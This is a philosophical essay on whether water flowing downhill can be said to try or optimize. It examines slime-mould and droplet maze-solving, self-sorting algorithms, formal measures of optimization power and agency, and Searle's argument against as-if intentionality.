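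Minsky also remarks that "intelligence" is our name for whichever problem-solving processes we don't yet understand. Water would not count as intelligent by that standard, because hydrologists know how a lake fills, but neither would people once psychologists had explained how they solve problems. The remark is better as a description of how people use the word than as a test for intelligence.

Wolfram doubts that any general definition of intelligence will exclude fluids. Adaptation, for example, can be said to occur whenever something satisfies a constraint, as when a fluid flowing round a complicated object minimises the energy it dissipates. Even abstraction occurs in any system we view as computing. Wolfram therefore guesses that a workable definition will always depend on rather specific details of human intelligence.

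This is a strong argument against definitions that rely on a single feature. It is weaker against Coelho Mollo's combination of four features and against James's test, which a frog passes and a bubble fails without any comparison to people. Yet Coelho Mollo's list uses the word "appropriate" throughout, and what is appropriate depends on the system's goals. Wherever water flows, its behavior is appropriate if its goal is to get down, but not if it has no goal. Someone has to decide which goals a system plausibly has, and that decision could reintroduce a human standard.

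### A slime mould that withdraws from the long way round

The best-known maze-solver without a brain is *Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mould. It is a single giant cell with many nuclei, and its body is a network of tubes that contract and pump fluid back and forth. *Applications to Biological Networks of Adaptive Hagen-Poiseuille Flow on Graphs* (Valente, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers let the mould cover an entire maze and put food at both ends. Over time, the mould withdrew from the dead ends and the longer routes, leaving a tube along the shortest path between the two pieces of food.

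The mould is everywhere in the maze from the beginning, rather than searching from the entrance for the exit, and it solves the problem by withdrawing from the worse routes. A fair comparison would be a maze of pipes already full of water, with a pump at one end and a drain at the other. The water in the dead ends would stand still, and more would flow through a short route than through a long one of the same width. So the flow already differs between the routes, but unlike the mould, the water would keep using the long one.

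A simpler experiment isolates the difference. The mould fills a ring, and two pieces of food divide it into one arc of 13 millimetres and another of 42. The mould keeps the short arc. Solé and Pla-Mauri (2025), in *Cognition as least action*, analyse this with a model in which tubes grow when fluid flows through them and otherwise shrink:

dD/dt = |Q|^μ − δD

D is the conductance of a tube, or how easily fluid passes through it. Q is the flow, δ is the rate at which unused tubes decay, and μ sets how strongly flow makes a tube grow.

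Suppose both arcs start with a conductance of 0.5, the total flow is 1, and μ and δ are both 1. The flow through each arc is inversely proportional to its length, so the short arc carries 42/55, or about 0.76, and the long one carries 0.24. The short arc's conductance therefore grows at a rate of 0.76 − 0.5 = 0.26, and the long arc's shrinks at the same rate. This sends more of the flow through the short arc, and the long one eventually disappears. A branch that leads nowhere has no flow, so the tube decays. In another experiment, with food at two ends of a T-shaped channel and none at the third, the branch without food shrinks.

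Solé and Pla-Mauri derive the same result from energy. A tube of length L costs energy to push fluid through and energy to maintain. If the flow is I and k is the cost of upkeep, the total is

F = I²L/D + kLD.

A wider tube lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest when D = I/√k, where F = 2I√k · L. F is then proportional to length, so it is 42/13, or about 3.2, times as large for the long arc as for the short one. Keeping both arcs also gives a larger F than keeping only the short one.

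They conclude that the mould's apparent intelligence in such mazes doesn't reflect "an intrinsic cognitive faculty", and they list water percolating through porous ground as a comparable case. *On Having No Head* draws the opposite conclusion from similar mathematics. It treats a minimising principle in a living thing as a "base case" of goal-directed activity, from which to understand more complicated kinds. The two papers disagree about whether a physical explanation replaces talk of goals or shows what goals consist of, but hardly at all about how the tubes behave.

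The physical explanation also covers less than the phrase "least action" suggests. Solé and Pla-Mauri apply the principle to the flow at each moment. The growth and shrinkage of the tubes selects the route, and this follows a separate rule by which the system gradually loses free energy. The outcome also depends on μ. If μ is below 1, the mould keeps loops and spare routes, which are less efficient but survive damage better. The model starts with the network and the food already in place, so it doesn't explain how the mould finds food.

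In the wild, the mould's activity is largely a search for food. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* describes how the cell first spreads outwards, then prunes back the regions where it met no nutrients. The cell also leaves behind secretions that may keep it from exploring the same ground twice. When it finds food, nearby tubes release a softening agent that widens them. *Thoughts from the forest floor* calls this a physical memory of the food's location, but notes that memory in the broad sense is also common in non-living things.

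The mould therefore responds to a route's whole length, whereas a lake responds only to the height of its lowest pass. Unlike a lake, the mould also withdraws from poor routes and uses energy from food to explore. A river is most like the mould, but its record of past flow is in the ground, while the mould's is in its own body.

### Droplets that turn back

Some nonliving droplets can get through mazes. *Chemotaxis and auto-chemotaxis of self-propelling artificial droplet swimmers* (Jin, Krüger and Maaß, 2016) describes oil droplets in water containing a surfactant, a soap-like substance that lowers surface tension. As the oil dissolves, surface tension becomes uneven around the droplet, creating flows that propel it towards fresher surfactant.

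The droplets started at one end of a small maze, with solid surfactant at the other. In a control experiment, the maze held the same solution but no added solid. The shortest path was 6 millimetres. Droplets that got all the way through travelled an average of 9.2 millimetres with the added surfactant and 15.5 without it. The advantage appeared only after about 20 minutes, when the surfactant had spread through the maze. From then on, more than 80 per cent of the paths were close to the shortest length.

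The control shows that the surfactant's concentration gradient selects the route. The surfactant spreads from the exit, so its concentration falls with distance along the channels, and the droplets move towards higher concentrations. Most of the searching is over before a droplet reaches a junction. *Physical maze solvers. All twelve prototypes implement 1961 Lee algorithm* (2016) compares devices of this kind to the Lee algorithm, in which a program numbers the squares of a maze outwards from the destination, then traces a path back through falling numbers. In the physical versions, a spreading chemical takes the place of the numbers, and a droplet or a streak of dye makes the path visible.

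A hillside also gives water a direction at every point, but it has hollows because its slope did not form from the sea inland. The droplets follow their slope about as simply as water follows the ground, but their slope is better because a chemical that spreads from a single source normally has no false peaks in concentration to trap them.

Mukhopadhyay, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated decision-making by chemical echolocation in active droplets*, removed the chemical at the exit. Their droplets, about four millimetres across, slowly release a polymer that lowers the surface tension of the water, and the resulting flows push them away from wherever the polymer is concentrated. The polymer builds up in a dead end but spreads out into open water from the channel that leads to the exit, so at a junction the droplet tends to move away from the dead end.

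The team ran 60 droplets through the maze, which had 17 junctions. The droplets got out in 321 seconds on average. About 80 per cent of their first choices at the junctions were correct, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. At 80 per cent, a droplet makes three or four wrong turns on the way and has about a 2 per cent chance of making none, compared with about 1 in 131,000 if it chose at random. So most of the droplets' success depends on turning back as well as on choosing correctly.

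The mechanism works only at certain speeds. The chemical has to travel to the dead end and back, and the droplet has to respond in about that time or less. Both have to happen much faster than the droplet would wander the length of the dead end at random. In simulations, when the droplet responded only weakly to the chemical, it entered either branch about equally often. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also simulated a droplet that followed a chemical from the exit through the same maze. It took 191 minutes on average, against 78 for the droplet that avoided its own chemical, because the signal from the exit was too weak near the start. (The simulated droplets were much slower than the real ones.)

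Unlike a trickle, these droplets can respond to a dead end before reaching its far wall, and they can come back out. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this decision-making, but they stress that it is purely physical and that the droplet doesn't process information as an organism does. A large closed chamber would probably also attract the droplet, at least until the polymer built up there, so the droplet isn't heading for the exit as such.

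A droplet that backs out of a dead end has made a detour through the maze, but in terms of polymer concentration it has only moved from higher to lower, as the Niger only moves from higher ground to lower. Here, though, the droplet changes the concentrations as it goes, so a dead end that attracts it when empty repels it as it fills with polymer. A lake does something similar when it raises its own surface until the way over the pass leads down. The droplet has the advantage of being separate from the polymer that fills the dead end, so it is free to leave.

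### Numbers that sort themselves

*Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) makes the surprising claim, based on a computer experiment, that simple programs for putting a row of numbers in order can take detours. Normally one central procedure moves all the numbers, but in this experiment each number, called a cell, follows its own rule. In the simplest version, bubble sort, a cell swaps places with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller. The researchers also "froze" some cells, so that they didn't move when the rule required it.

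The rows still sorted themselves, and they handled frozen cells better than the central versions did. Over 100 runs, bubble sort ended with an average of no errors when the row had one frozen cell that others could push aside, and 2.64 errors when it had three. No cell had a rule for dealing with a broken neighbour. Water gets round a boulder in a similarly undirected way, because each part of the flow responds only to what is next to it.

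Zhang and colleagues also report "delayed gratification", in which a row temporarily becomes less sorted before it is fully sorted. They connect this with James's filings, which can't move away from the magnet to reach it. If the claim is right, a few lines of code can produce a kind of detour that is impossible for a trickle of water.

The result depends heavily on how they measure order. Their "Sortedness" is the percentage of cells that are larger than the cell before them, with the first cell always counted as correct. Take the row 2, 4, 1, 3. Three of its four cells count as correct, so its Sortedness is 75 per cent. The cells then make three swaps:

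| Row | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 0 |

Sortedness falls by 25 points and then rises by 50. Zhang and colleagues score delayed gratification as the rise minus the fall, divided by the fall, so this row gets (50 − 25) / 25 = 1. But the last column, which counts all pairs in the wrong order, neighbouring or not, falls at every step. The same would happen in any row, because swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order corrects that pair and doesn't change the order of any other. Under the bubble rule and a similar rule called insertion sort, no swap increases this count. Freezing cells prevents some swaps, but the others still reduce it.

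The dip in Sortedness is therefore like the Niger's journey inland. It looks like a detour by one measure but is steady progress by another that fits the cells' rule more closely.

Zhang and colleagues saw part of this problem. They point out that something moving at random would also go backwards sometimes, so delayed gratification should count only if it responds to obstacles. They therefore compared rows with different numbers of frozen cells. For bubble sort, the average score rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. For insertion sort, it rose from 1.10 with none to 1.19 with three. A third rule, selection sort, showed no clear trend.

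So most of the effect appears even without obstacles, but the increase with frozen cells still needs an explanation. Zhang and colleagues interpret it as evidence that the rows backtrack more when they meet defects. A simpler possibility is that frozen cells change the order of the remaining swaps, and that some orders produce deeper dips in Sortedness than others. One could test this by freezing the same cells and choosing at random among the swaps that the rule still allows. If the scores rose just as much, the increase would not be evidence that the cells had found a way around the frozen ones.

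## Measures that give route-finding a number

The self-sorting numbers took detours by one measure of order and made steady progress by another. A general measure, chosen before anyone sees the results, might avoid this problem. Researchers have proposed several, mostly to tell when an organism or machine is pursuing a goal, or how well it searches. None of them requires a mind, so we can apply them to water.

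### A wide basin and a small target

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, calls something an optimizing system if it tends to move from a broad range of starting states (its "basin of attraction") to a much smaller set of target states, even after disturbances. This definition is close to persistence and plasticity, but it also compares the sizes of the two sets. One example is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.41421. A satellite doesn't qualify, for the same reason that the Moon lacks persistence.

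A ball in a valley qualifies only weakly. Like the marble in a bowl, it returns to the bottom if moved, but a barrier can stop it, and it won't roll if reshaped into a cube. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. Flint sees a continuous gradient between the two cases.

Flint also discusses a bottle cap, which Daniel Filan had used as a problem case for other definitions. The cap keeps water in the bottle, and the inside of the bottle is a small target compared with all the places the water could be. Flint excludes the cap because the water starts in the bottle, so the basin is no larger than the target. If someone moves a drop outside, the cap does not bring it back.

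A lake in a hollow is different, because a bucket of its water thrown onto the bank runs back in. Water on a hillside therefore qualifies for the same reasons as the ball. With a steady supply it is slightly more robust, because it can rise behind a barrier and spill over, but a hard frost stops it.

Flint also asks how easily a tiny change can give a system a different target. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot take the ball somewhere else, but a microscopic change to the valley generally can't redirect the ball that rolls into it. Water is usually like the ball in the valley. A person with a spade could decide which of two passes a lake spills over if their heights differed by only a centimetre, but such a close match would be a coincidence.

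Flint applies the definition to the water and the hillside together. Flint thinks we generally can't divide an optimizing system into a part that does the optimizing and a part that undergoes it, any more than we can say whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. So even if the hillside and its water form an optimizing system, it doesn't follow that the water is trying to do anything.

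### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, offers a single number. List the possible outcomes, rank them from best to worst, and count how many are at least as good as the one that occurred. If there are N outcomes and n of them are at least as good, the score in bits is

log₂(N / n).

Suppose a map divides a hillside into 2²⁰ cells (about a million), all draining to one outlet, and we rank the cells by height, with the lowest best. Only one cell, the outlet itself, is at least as low as the outlet, so water that reaches it scores log₂(2²⁰ / 1) = 20 bits, the same as correctly calling 20 coin tosses in a row. If a trickle stops in a hollow and 1,024 cells are at least as low as the one where it stops, it scores 10 bits.

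The score depends heavily on how we rank the cells. If we put the highest cells first, every cell is at least as good as the outlet, and the same flow scores zero. If we rank cells by their distance from a village halfway up, the water might score one or two bits. Nothing in the water determines which ranking to use, and we choose height because we have already seen where water goes.

A reader commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* asked whether the principle of least action is infinitely intelligent, since the path it picks out has less action than any alternative the reader could think of. There are infinitely many possible paths, so if they are ranked by action, the path with the least gets an infinite score. But physicists defined action so that real paths would rank this way, and a high score is impressive only if the ranking isn't derived from the behaviour it scores.

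The score also depends on what would have happened without any optimization. Counting every cell equally amounts to assuming that raindrops would have stayed where they landed, which gives a drop a one-in-a-million chance of ending up at the outlet. If the baseline is instead ordinary rain, which runs downhill, reaching the outlet is certain and the score is log₂ 1 = 0.

Yudkowsky adds two conditions for treating something as having wants. Describing what it wants and how powerful it is should shorten our description of what happens, and there should be no better description that makes talk of optimization unnecessary. If a coin always comes up heads, we can just say that, without adding that it wants to. "Water wants to be low" seems to fail in the same way, since "water runs downhill" is just as short.

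On this view, talk of optimization is most useful when we can predict a narrow final outcome but not the steps in between. In a turbulent stream, for example, we can predict that each drop will end up at the bottom, but not its path through the rapids. But we can also predict this just from knowing that water runs downhill, without mentioning wants.

Nor does Yudkowsky equate bits with intelligence, which the essay defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization". That definition requires generality, which water lacks.

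Another reader pointed out that the score ignores how hard the landscape is. A climber who can only go up a single hill gets the same score for reaching its top as one who finds the highest peak in a mountain range of the same size. The reader suggested scoring each climber over a whole class of landscapes. Suppose there are four maps of 2²⁰ cells each. A trickle reaches the lowest cell on one map, but on each of the others it stops at a cell in a hollow, and a quarter of the map's cells are at least as low as that one. Its average is (20 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 6.5 bits. With enough rain to fill every hollow, the overflow reaches the lowest cell on all four maps and averages 20 bits, so this version at least distinguishes a trickle from a flood.

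### Is flowing downhill an optimization process?

In a debate about water on the forum where these essays appear, one participant argued that water flowing downhill is an optimization process that optimizes entropy (roughly, how widely energy is spread out). The basic laws of motion work equally well in reverse, so water could in principle run uphill. It runs downhill because its energy can spread out as heat in vastly more ways than that heat can gather and lift it.

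An opponent replied that a quantity can rise steadily without anything optimizing it. A country's economy may grow every year, but this doesn't show that the country is a process for maximizing output. The opponent also objected that one has to watch the water first and then invent an objective that fits what it does.

A third participant thought that this second complaint, if sound, would also apply to biologists, who work out which organisms are fit by observing which ones leave offspring, and to economists, who infer people's preferences from their choices. The participant still refused to call water an optimization process, because nobody can easily give it a different target. A change in the environment can redirect evolution, and training can change a person's tastes, but it is hard to imagine changing what "downhill" means for water. The participant might accept iron balls rolling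 on a table above movable magnets as an optimization process.

The defender of water answered that it can find a low point on any surface someone builds. This seems right, and it weakens the objection. If changing the environment counts as giving evolution a new target, then reshaping the ground should count as giving water one.

In a separate discussion, someone compared water with an imaginary machine that turns everything it can into paperclips. In a new place, the machine would predictably make a lot of paperclips, and water would predictably wet the floor and leave the ceiling dry. Another participant accepted that gravity was an optimization process but considered it a weak one, because it has few ways to rearrange things and only one kind of target. By contrast, someone who could build the paperclip machine could probably have built one that makes shoes instead.

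This view of water as a weak optimizer fits Flint's definition and seems the most reasonable position in the dispute. But it gives the broad notion of intelligence little support, because the ball in the valley is also a weak optimizer, even though it doesn't find a way round anything.

### How much better than wandering

Chis-Ciure and Levin compare a system with a blind search. They first describe the problem: the possible states, the moves between them and what each move costs, the moves that are physically impossible, how good each state is, and how far ahead the system can look. They then compare the average cost of reaching the goal by random moves with the system's own average cost:

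K = log₁₀(cost of random search / cost for the system).

A score of 0 means no better than chance, and each additional point means ten times more efficient.

Their simplest example is an amoeba that crawls ten cell lengths, or 100 micrometres, towards the source of a chemical. They estimate from measurements of how far such cells wander that a random crawl would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. The amoeba takes about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times as efficient, and K is between 2.18 and 2.30. With another common formula for the random crawl, K is between 1.88 and 2.00.

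The flatworms that grow barium-resistant heads score about 21. Around 2,700 of their genes change activity as they do so. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that resistance requires the right change in ten of these genes, which gives about 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations. If 100,000 cells each switched to a new combination every 30 hours, going through them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. That is roughly 10²¹ times as long as the worms take, which is 37 days, or 3.2 million seconds.

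They call this estimate very conservative, but it assumes that only one combination works. If a million combinations worked equally well, a random search would succeed about a million times sooner, and K would drop to about 15. The blind search also does not use information from combinations that nearly work. The value of 21 therefore depends heavily on a hypothetical search.

Now take water in a sloping corridor of 100 cells, with a wall at the top and an outlet at the bottom. Water that starts in the top cell and runs steadily down gets out in 100 steps. A random walker is equally likely to step up or down, except at the wall, where it can only step down. Getting from the top cell to the next takes 1 step. Getting one cell further takes 3 steps on average, because the walker often goes back up first. The next cell takes 5, and so on, so the total is

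1 + 3 + 5 + … + 199 = 100² = 10,000 steps.

Water is 100 times as efficient, so K = 2, about the same as the amoeba's score. In a corridor of 150 to 200 cells, water would match the amoeba's higher range exactly. A corridor of 1,000 cells would give K = 3, although water does nothing different in a longer corridor. K rises here with the corridor's length, even though Chis-Ciure and Levin describe it as automatically normalised for a task's difficulty.

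The random walker is the null model, the unintelligent baseline for the comparison. It ignores gravity, which is a strange thing for anything on a slope to do. If we let gravity influence its steps, water's score falls:

| Chance that the null model steps down | Average steps to the outlet | K for water |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 | 2.00 |
| 51% | 3,773 | 1.58 |
| 75% | 199 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 |

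In the last row, the null model does exactly what water does. The same flow down the same corridor can therefore score as well as an amoeba or no better than chance, depending on which baseline we choose.

Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is "only as good as the null model" and require the random search to obey the same physical constraints as the system. If climbing a cell unaided counts as physically impossible for water, the random search can't climb either, and water scores 0.

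A defender of the broad notion could object that a useful baseline has to leave something out. An amoeba would also score 0 if its null model included all of its chemistry, and so would a person if the model included everything that happens in the brain.

Without the chemical that guides it, an amoeba still crawls, but in no particular direction. Comparing its movement with and without the chemical shows how much the guidance contributes. The oil droplets that followed surfactant through a maze allow the same comparison, although they aren't alive. If distance is the quantity compared, their average paths without and with the extra surfactant give K = log₁₀(15.5 / 9.2), or about 0.23.

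We can't do this with water, because gravity both moves it and sets its direction. If we level the corridor, the water spreads out and stops instead of wandering through it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) suggests that a baseline could describe what happens if an agent doesn't act or takes some default action. An amoeba without guidance has such a default, but the only default for water on a slope is to run down it.

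One reason to include gravity in the baseline is that the broad notion distinguishes having a drive from finding a way, so a score for finding a way shouldn't include what the drive does unaided. On an open slope, subtracting the drive's contribution leaves nothing, so K is 0.

A lake's score depends on the null model. If the null model is a single drop that always moves to the lowest neighbouring cell, the drop never leaves the first hollow, so a lake that fills the hollow and spills over scores infinitely high. If the null model also includes pressure and a steady inflow, the lake scores 0. The second null model seems fairer, since a lake without inflow never spills over.

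### Goals against simple rules

Instead of comparing a system with random behaviour, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing it. A device description is a rule that gives the system's response to each input. An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will mostly choose the best actions for reaching it. If D and G are the probabilities that the two kinds of description give to the observed behaviour, and both kinds were equally likely to begin with, then the probability that the system is an agent is

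G / (G + D).

They tested this with a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the result favoured the agent description by about 940 to 1. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, the result still favoured the agent description by about 98,000 to 1, because few simple rules would have led it there. But when it moved along the walls and turned whenever one was in front of it, the result favoured the device description by at least 30 million to 1. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains this movement better than saying that the triangle wanted to avoid the walls.

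A stream resembles the triangle by the walls. Suppose it takes 20 steps across a grid with four directions, always to the lowest neighbouring cell, and 15 of these steps lie on the shortest route to the sea. A device rule that predicts the lowest neighbour, with a 5 per cent allowance for error, gives the whole path a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. An agent description with the goal of reaching the sea quickly does best if it allows for errors a quarter of the time, divided among the three wrong directions. It gives the path a probability of

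0.75¹⁵ × (0.25 / 3)⁵ ≈ 0.00000005.

The comparison favors the device description by almost 7 million to 1. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about a falling stone. Someone who says the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newtonian physics predicts directly.

The result changes if we give the water a more modest goal. The formal definition allows agents that consider only the immediate reward of each step. Such an agent, rewarded for being as low as possible after its next move, would make the same 20 moves as the stream. The two descriptions would then be about equally simple and accurate, so the probability that the stream is an agent would be close to one half. Orseau and colleagues place thermostats on the same borderline, because "if temperature is below the command, start heating" is about as simple as "make sure the temperature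 is close to the command". In these borderline cases, the agent description adds no information to the device rule.

### A fork with its ends swapped

All these measures score what a system actually does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that this isn't enough to identify an agent. The behaviour of a rock that exactly fits a pipe may look ideal for stopping the flow, but the rock wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper proposes that agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

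Their main example is a mouse on ice, with an empty square on either side of it. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. The mouse moves the way it chooses 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If experimenters put the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse has time to learn this, it starts choosing left. It should also change direction if the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

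To give water a similar test, suppose a dry channel forks. The steeper branch drops one metre in its first ten and ends in a closed hollow. The gentler branch drops one metre in fifty and leads to the sea. The first trickle takes the steeper branch and ends in the hollow. Engineers then drain the channel and leave the fork unchanged but swap the downstream ends, so the steeper branch leads to the sea and the gentler one to the hollow. The next trickle takes the steeper branch again and reaches the sea.

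From the second trial alone, we might have said that the water found its way to the sea. The two trials together show that the water's choice of branch did not depend on where the branches led. A hiker with a map who wanted to reach the sea would have taken the gentler branch in the first trial and the steeper one in the second.

The defender can ask for more time, since Kenton and colleagues allow the mouse many trials to learn. If the hollow's rim is higher than the fork, water in the original layout eventually backs up to the fork, and later water takes the gentler branch to the sea. After the swap, the steeper branch never backs up, so water keeps using it. In the long run, then, the stream's turn does depend on where the branches lead, and it reaches the sea in both layouts.

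This is the best case for water, but it doesn't meet the definition. Kenton and colleagues distinguish a change in a system's circumstances from a change in the rule it follows. The water follows the same rule throughout, and only its level at the fork changes. If someone drains the hollow, the next trickle flows into it again, whereas a mouse that has learned where the cheese is can use that knowledge on the next trial.

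They also require the adaptation to disappear when the action no longer affects the outcome. Suppose someone fills the hollow with a hose on some days and drains it on others, so its level no longer depends on which way the stream turned. The stream still turns away from the steeper branch whenever the hollow is full. It responds to the level even when its turns don't affect that level, so it isn't adapting to their consequences.

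This test is strict enough to exclude a thermostat too, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. Kenton and colleagues also exclude most programs trained by trial and error, because their behaviour is fixed once training ends. But they count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, since designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. A canal together with its engineers would also pass. A natural stream would not, because it has no designers and nothing in its history would have given it a different rule if the sea had been somewhere else.

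The fork also reveals a weakness in a more recent measure. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's intentional stance and measures how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than a uniform guess does. For each choice, the measure takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the best goal-based model gave to what the system did, and subtracts the logarithm of the probability under a uniform guess. The average of these differences is the score for a single decision.

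For a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the goal-based model averages −0.50 and a coin toss averages −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese and one that always moves away from it both score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. MacDermott and colleagues accept the equal scores because consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success, though they note that one could give the mouse that always moves away a negative score instead.

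Suppose the proposed goal is to reach the sea, and we consider only the first trickle at the fork in each trial. The trickle always takes the wrong branch in the original layout and always takes the correct one after the swap. In both layouts it gets the maximum score for heading to the sea, 0.69, although it never responds to where the sea is.

The problem goes away if we score both layouts together, as in the mouse example, where the cheese may be on either side. The water then takes the branch that leads to the sea only half the time, so no model based on reaching the sea can predict its path better than a coin toss, and the score is 0. If the proposed goal is instead to take the steeper branch, and we vary which side is steeper, the water scores 0.69. But that score depends on a baseline that ignores gravity. A baseline that included water's tendency to take the steeper branch would already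 predict every turn, so the goal would add nothing.

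## The objection that everything would count

Under the broad notion, water counts as trying for reasons that also apply to marbles and rubber bands, and it isn't obvious what would stop them from applying to everything. Searle made a similar argument in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), using an example he had also published in 1989. He wrote that we can describe water flowing downhill as if it ingeniously looked for the line of least resistance, processed information, and calculated the size of the rocks, the angle of the slope and the pull of gravity. But he argued that "if water is mental, then everything is mental".

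In the book, the example supports one step of a longer argument about unconscious states. Taken on its own, and filled out with what Searle says elsewhere about a falling stone, it turns on five premises:

1. Water flowing downhill behaves as if it were trying to reach the bottom.
2. Whatever behaves as if it were trying really is trying.
3. Whatever is really trying has a mind.
4. Everything in the universe behaves as if it were trying to do something.
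5. Not everything has a mind.

These premises can't all be true. Premises 1 to 3 imply that water has a mind, and premises 2 to 4 imply that everything does, which contradicts premise 5. Searle rejects premise 2.

His reason for premise 4 is that everything follows laws of nature and therefore behaves with some regularity, as if it were following a rule or acting on a desire. A dropped stone, for example, behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the Earth and were obeying the rule s = ½gt², where s is the distance fallen, g is 9.8 metres per second squared and t is the time. After two seconds it has fallen 19.6 metres, which matches the formula.

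To explain what is wrong with premise 2, Searle compares three sentences about thirst. "I am thirsty" reports a real state of the speaker, and Searle calls its directedness intrinsic. "My lawn is thirsty" means that the lawn is in a condition in which a person would be thirsty, and he calls this directedness as-if. The French sentence for "I am very thirsty" has a meaning, but only because French speakers use it that way, so he calls its directedness derived. Water "trying" to flow downhill is another as-if case, and Searle says that as-if directedness isn't a kind of directedness at all.

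### Mass, bathtubs and reservoirs

Searle relies on a more general distinction between intrinsic features, which a thing has whether or not anyone observes it, and observer-relative features, which it has only because people use or regard it in a certain way. If everyone died, a bathtub would keep its mass, which is intrinsic, but it would no longer be a bathtub, because nobody would be left to treat it as one. Similarly, a hollow that holds 1.8 million tonnes of water does so whatever anyone thinks, but it is a reservoir only if people use it as one.

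On the broad notion, trying is mostly intrinsic in this sense. If everyone died tonight, rain would still run down the hillside and flow around the next landslide. The water's tendency to descend depends on the Earth, but this makes it relational, not observer-relative. Searle warns against confusing the two. The Moon, for example, is a satellite only in relation to the Earth, but it would be one even if nobody thought of it that way.

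It is harder to say whether the water's end depends on an observer, because we seem to choose whether to count the sea, the valley or just lower ground as the end. A defender of the broad notion can reply that an end is whatever state a thing settles into and returns to after a disturbance, which doesn't depend on an observer. We choose whether to call such a state an "end", but the state doesn't depend on that choice, just as mass doesn't depend on our calling it "mass".

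The claim that water calculates is much weaker. Suppose someone wants to know which of three numbers is smallest, digs a hollow with gaps in its rim at those three heights, and fills it with a hose. The water spills over at the lowest gap, but this gives the answer only to someone who has decided that heights stand for numbers. Searle thinks the same is true of every computer. In a passage reproduced in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Searle's Argument*, he says that nobody could discover that something is intrinsically a digital computer, because that depends on an observer who interprets its physical features as symbols. The broad notion doesn't require water to calculate anything, so its defender doesn't need this claim.

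### From trying to having a mind

The defender can keep premise 2, or something close to it, by giving up premise 3. On the broad notion, a thing can try without having any mental state. So even if everything tried, it wouldn't follow that anything had a mind.

Searle's vocabulary makes this option easy to miss. He writes mainly about intentionality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* (2003) defines as the power of minds to be about things or to represent them. If water had intentionality in that sense, it would have a mind by definition, but the words "drive" and "persistence" don't imply a mind.

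Searle also comes close to allowing a non-mentalistic sense of such words. People say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, that a carburettor knows when to enrich the fuel mixture, and that one computer has a bigger memory than another. He regards these as harmless metaphors and expects that they will eventually produce new literal meanings. "Memory" surely has one by now. If "try" also gained one, "the water is trying to get down" could be literally true and, as Searle says of the other examples, psychologically irrelevant, just as it is under the broad notion.

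Searle is arguing against people who think that as-if descriptions reveal what it is to have aims. He quotes an article in *Pharmacology* that calls the gut a "highly intelligent organ" with a "highly developed decision making ability", and asks whether anyone seriously thinks the gut decides things as the brain does. A defender of the broad notion can answer that the gut and the brain have something in common but differ greatly. But a defender who claims that a person's trying is nothing more than drive and persistence is open to the same criticism, and needs the same argument that Searle's opponents would need.

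### A word that applies to everything

Giving up premise 3 removes the absurdity, but a word that applied to everything would still be useless for sorting things. Suppose someone picks one of a hundred things at random and tells us only that it tries. If 50 of the things try, we learn log₂(100/50) = 1 bit of information. If 99 try, we learn log₂(100/99), or about 0.014 bits, and if all of them try, we learn nothing.

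The broad notion excludes some things, such as the Moon and a wine glass on a shelf, but it seems to cover most things that are running down towards a resting state, which is a very large and mixed class. A cup of tea cools to room temperature from any higher temperature, and does so again if someone reheats it. Smoke spreads through a room and goes under a door that blocks it.

Applying to everything isn't always a fault. Everything on the hillside has mass, which is Searle's example of an intrinsic feature. The concept is useful to physicists because things have different amounts of mass, and the amount affects how hard they are to move. "Trying" could be useful in the same way if we could say what a thing tries to do and how hard it tries, and learn something from the answer. We could measure how hard the water behind a dam pushes on the wall, but engineers already call that pressure,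 and they learn nothing more by calling it effort. So the best version of the objection is that "trying", applied this widely, adds nothing to "force" and "slope".

### The wind and the print command

Hauser (1994), in *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, denies that we have to choose between Searle's sharp line and a world full of minds. Searle holds that a person's raising an arm differs from the arm's merely going up because an intention causes the movement. Hauser points out that we make much the same distinction between a robot raising its arm and a technician lifting the arm to check its alignment. We even make a distinction of this kind for the wind. "The wind uprooted the tree" adds a cause to "the tree came up" without attributing an intention to the wind, so the wind acts in a weak but literal sense.

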